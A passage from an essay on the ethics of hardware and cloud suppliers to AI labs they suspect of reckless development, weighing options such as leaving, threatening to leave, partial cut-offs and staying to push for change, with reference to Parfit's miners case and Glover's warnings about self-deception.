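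A supplier would also struggle to tell whether a lab has improved. An inspector can find out whether a factory still holds its workers' passports, but a lab that has made a catastrophe less likely may look much the same as before. The supplier would have to judge the lab by its precautions. Since a catastrophe might be irreversible, the supplier can't wait for one to find out that its efforts have failed.

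### Leaving, threatening, cutting back or staying

A supplier has options between leaving and carrying on as before. Ethical Trading Initiative guidance defines "responsible disengagement" as withdrawing partly or fully in a way that limits the effects on people's rights.

Parfit's 1988 draft contains a case that seems to support the middle options. Ten miners are trapped by rising water in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Rescuers can close one of three gates. The first saves all ten if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other, the second does the reverse, and the third saves nine either way. If the two shafts are equally likely, the rescuers should close the third gate, even though one of the others would save all ten. A supplier that can't tell whether a lab is reckless might likewise prefer a measure that works fairly well either way. But if the lab can easily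 find another supplier, the middle options may do very little.

If others would supply the lab anyway, a full exit hardly slows it. Leaving ends the supplier's own part in the lab's work, gives the supplier's criticism more weight and might start one of Glover's spirals, but it also ends any influence the supplier had over the lab.

**A threat to leave** has little force if other companies have chips to spare, because the lab would lose almost nothing. A supplier would do better to threaten something the lab can't easily replace. Anthropic, for example, might fear losing Amazon's sales of Claude or the loan Amazon has promised more than losing Amazon's chips. But if the lab ignores the threat, the supplier has to carry it out at its own expense or back down.

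Microsoft ended some of its services to the Israeli defence ministry and kept providing the rest. A partial cut-off like this ends the supplier's direct part in the work it objects to while keeping the customer. But an AI lab could respond by moving the training run to another cloud and using the first supplier's machines for other work, so the supplier would still be helping with the run indirectly.

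A supplier that stays to press for change needs leverage, and a lab that could replace it within weeks can ignore most of the supplier's requests. But the supplier may still learn things it could report to a government, as Amazon did with the flaw in Claude Fable 5.

Staying is also the most profitable choice, so a supplier may talk itself into staying. Glover considered a scientist who takes the weapons job intending to work as slowly as he can, and warned that constant pretence at work might spread to the rest of his life. A cloud company's staff could end up defending the lab they had meant to reform. The company could guard against this by deciding in advance which changes it wants and when it will leave if it doesn't get them, even if leaving would do little more than end its own involvement.
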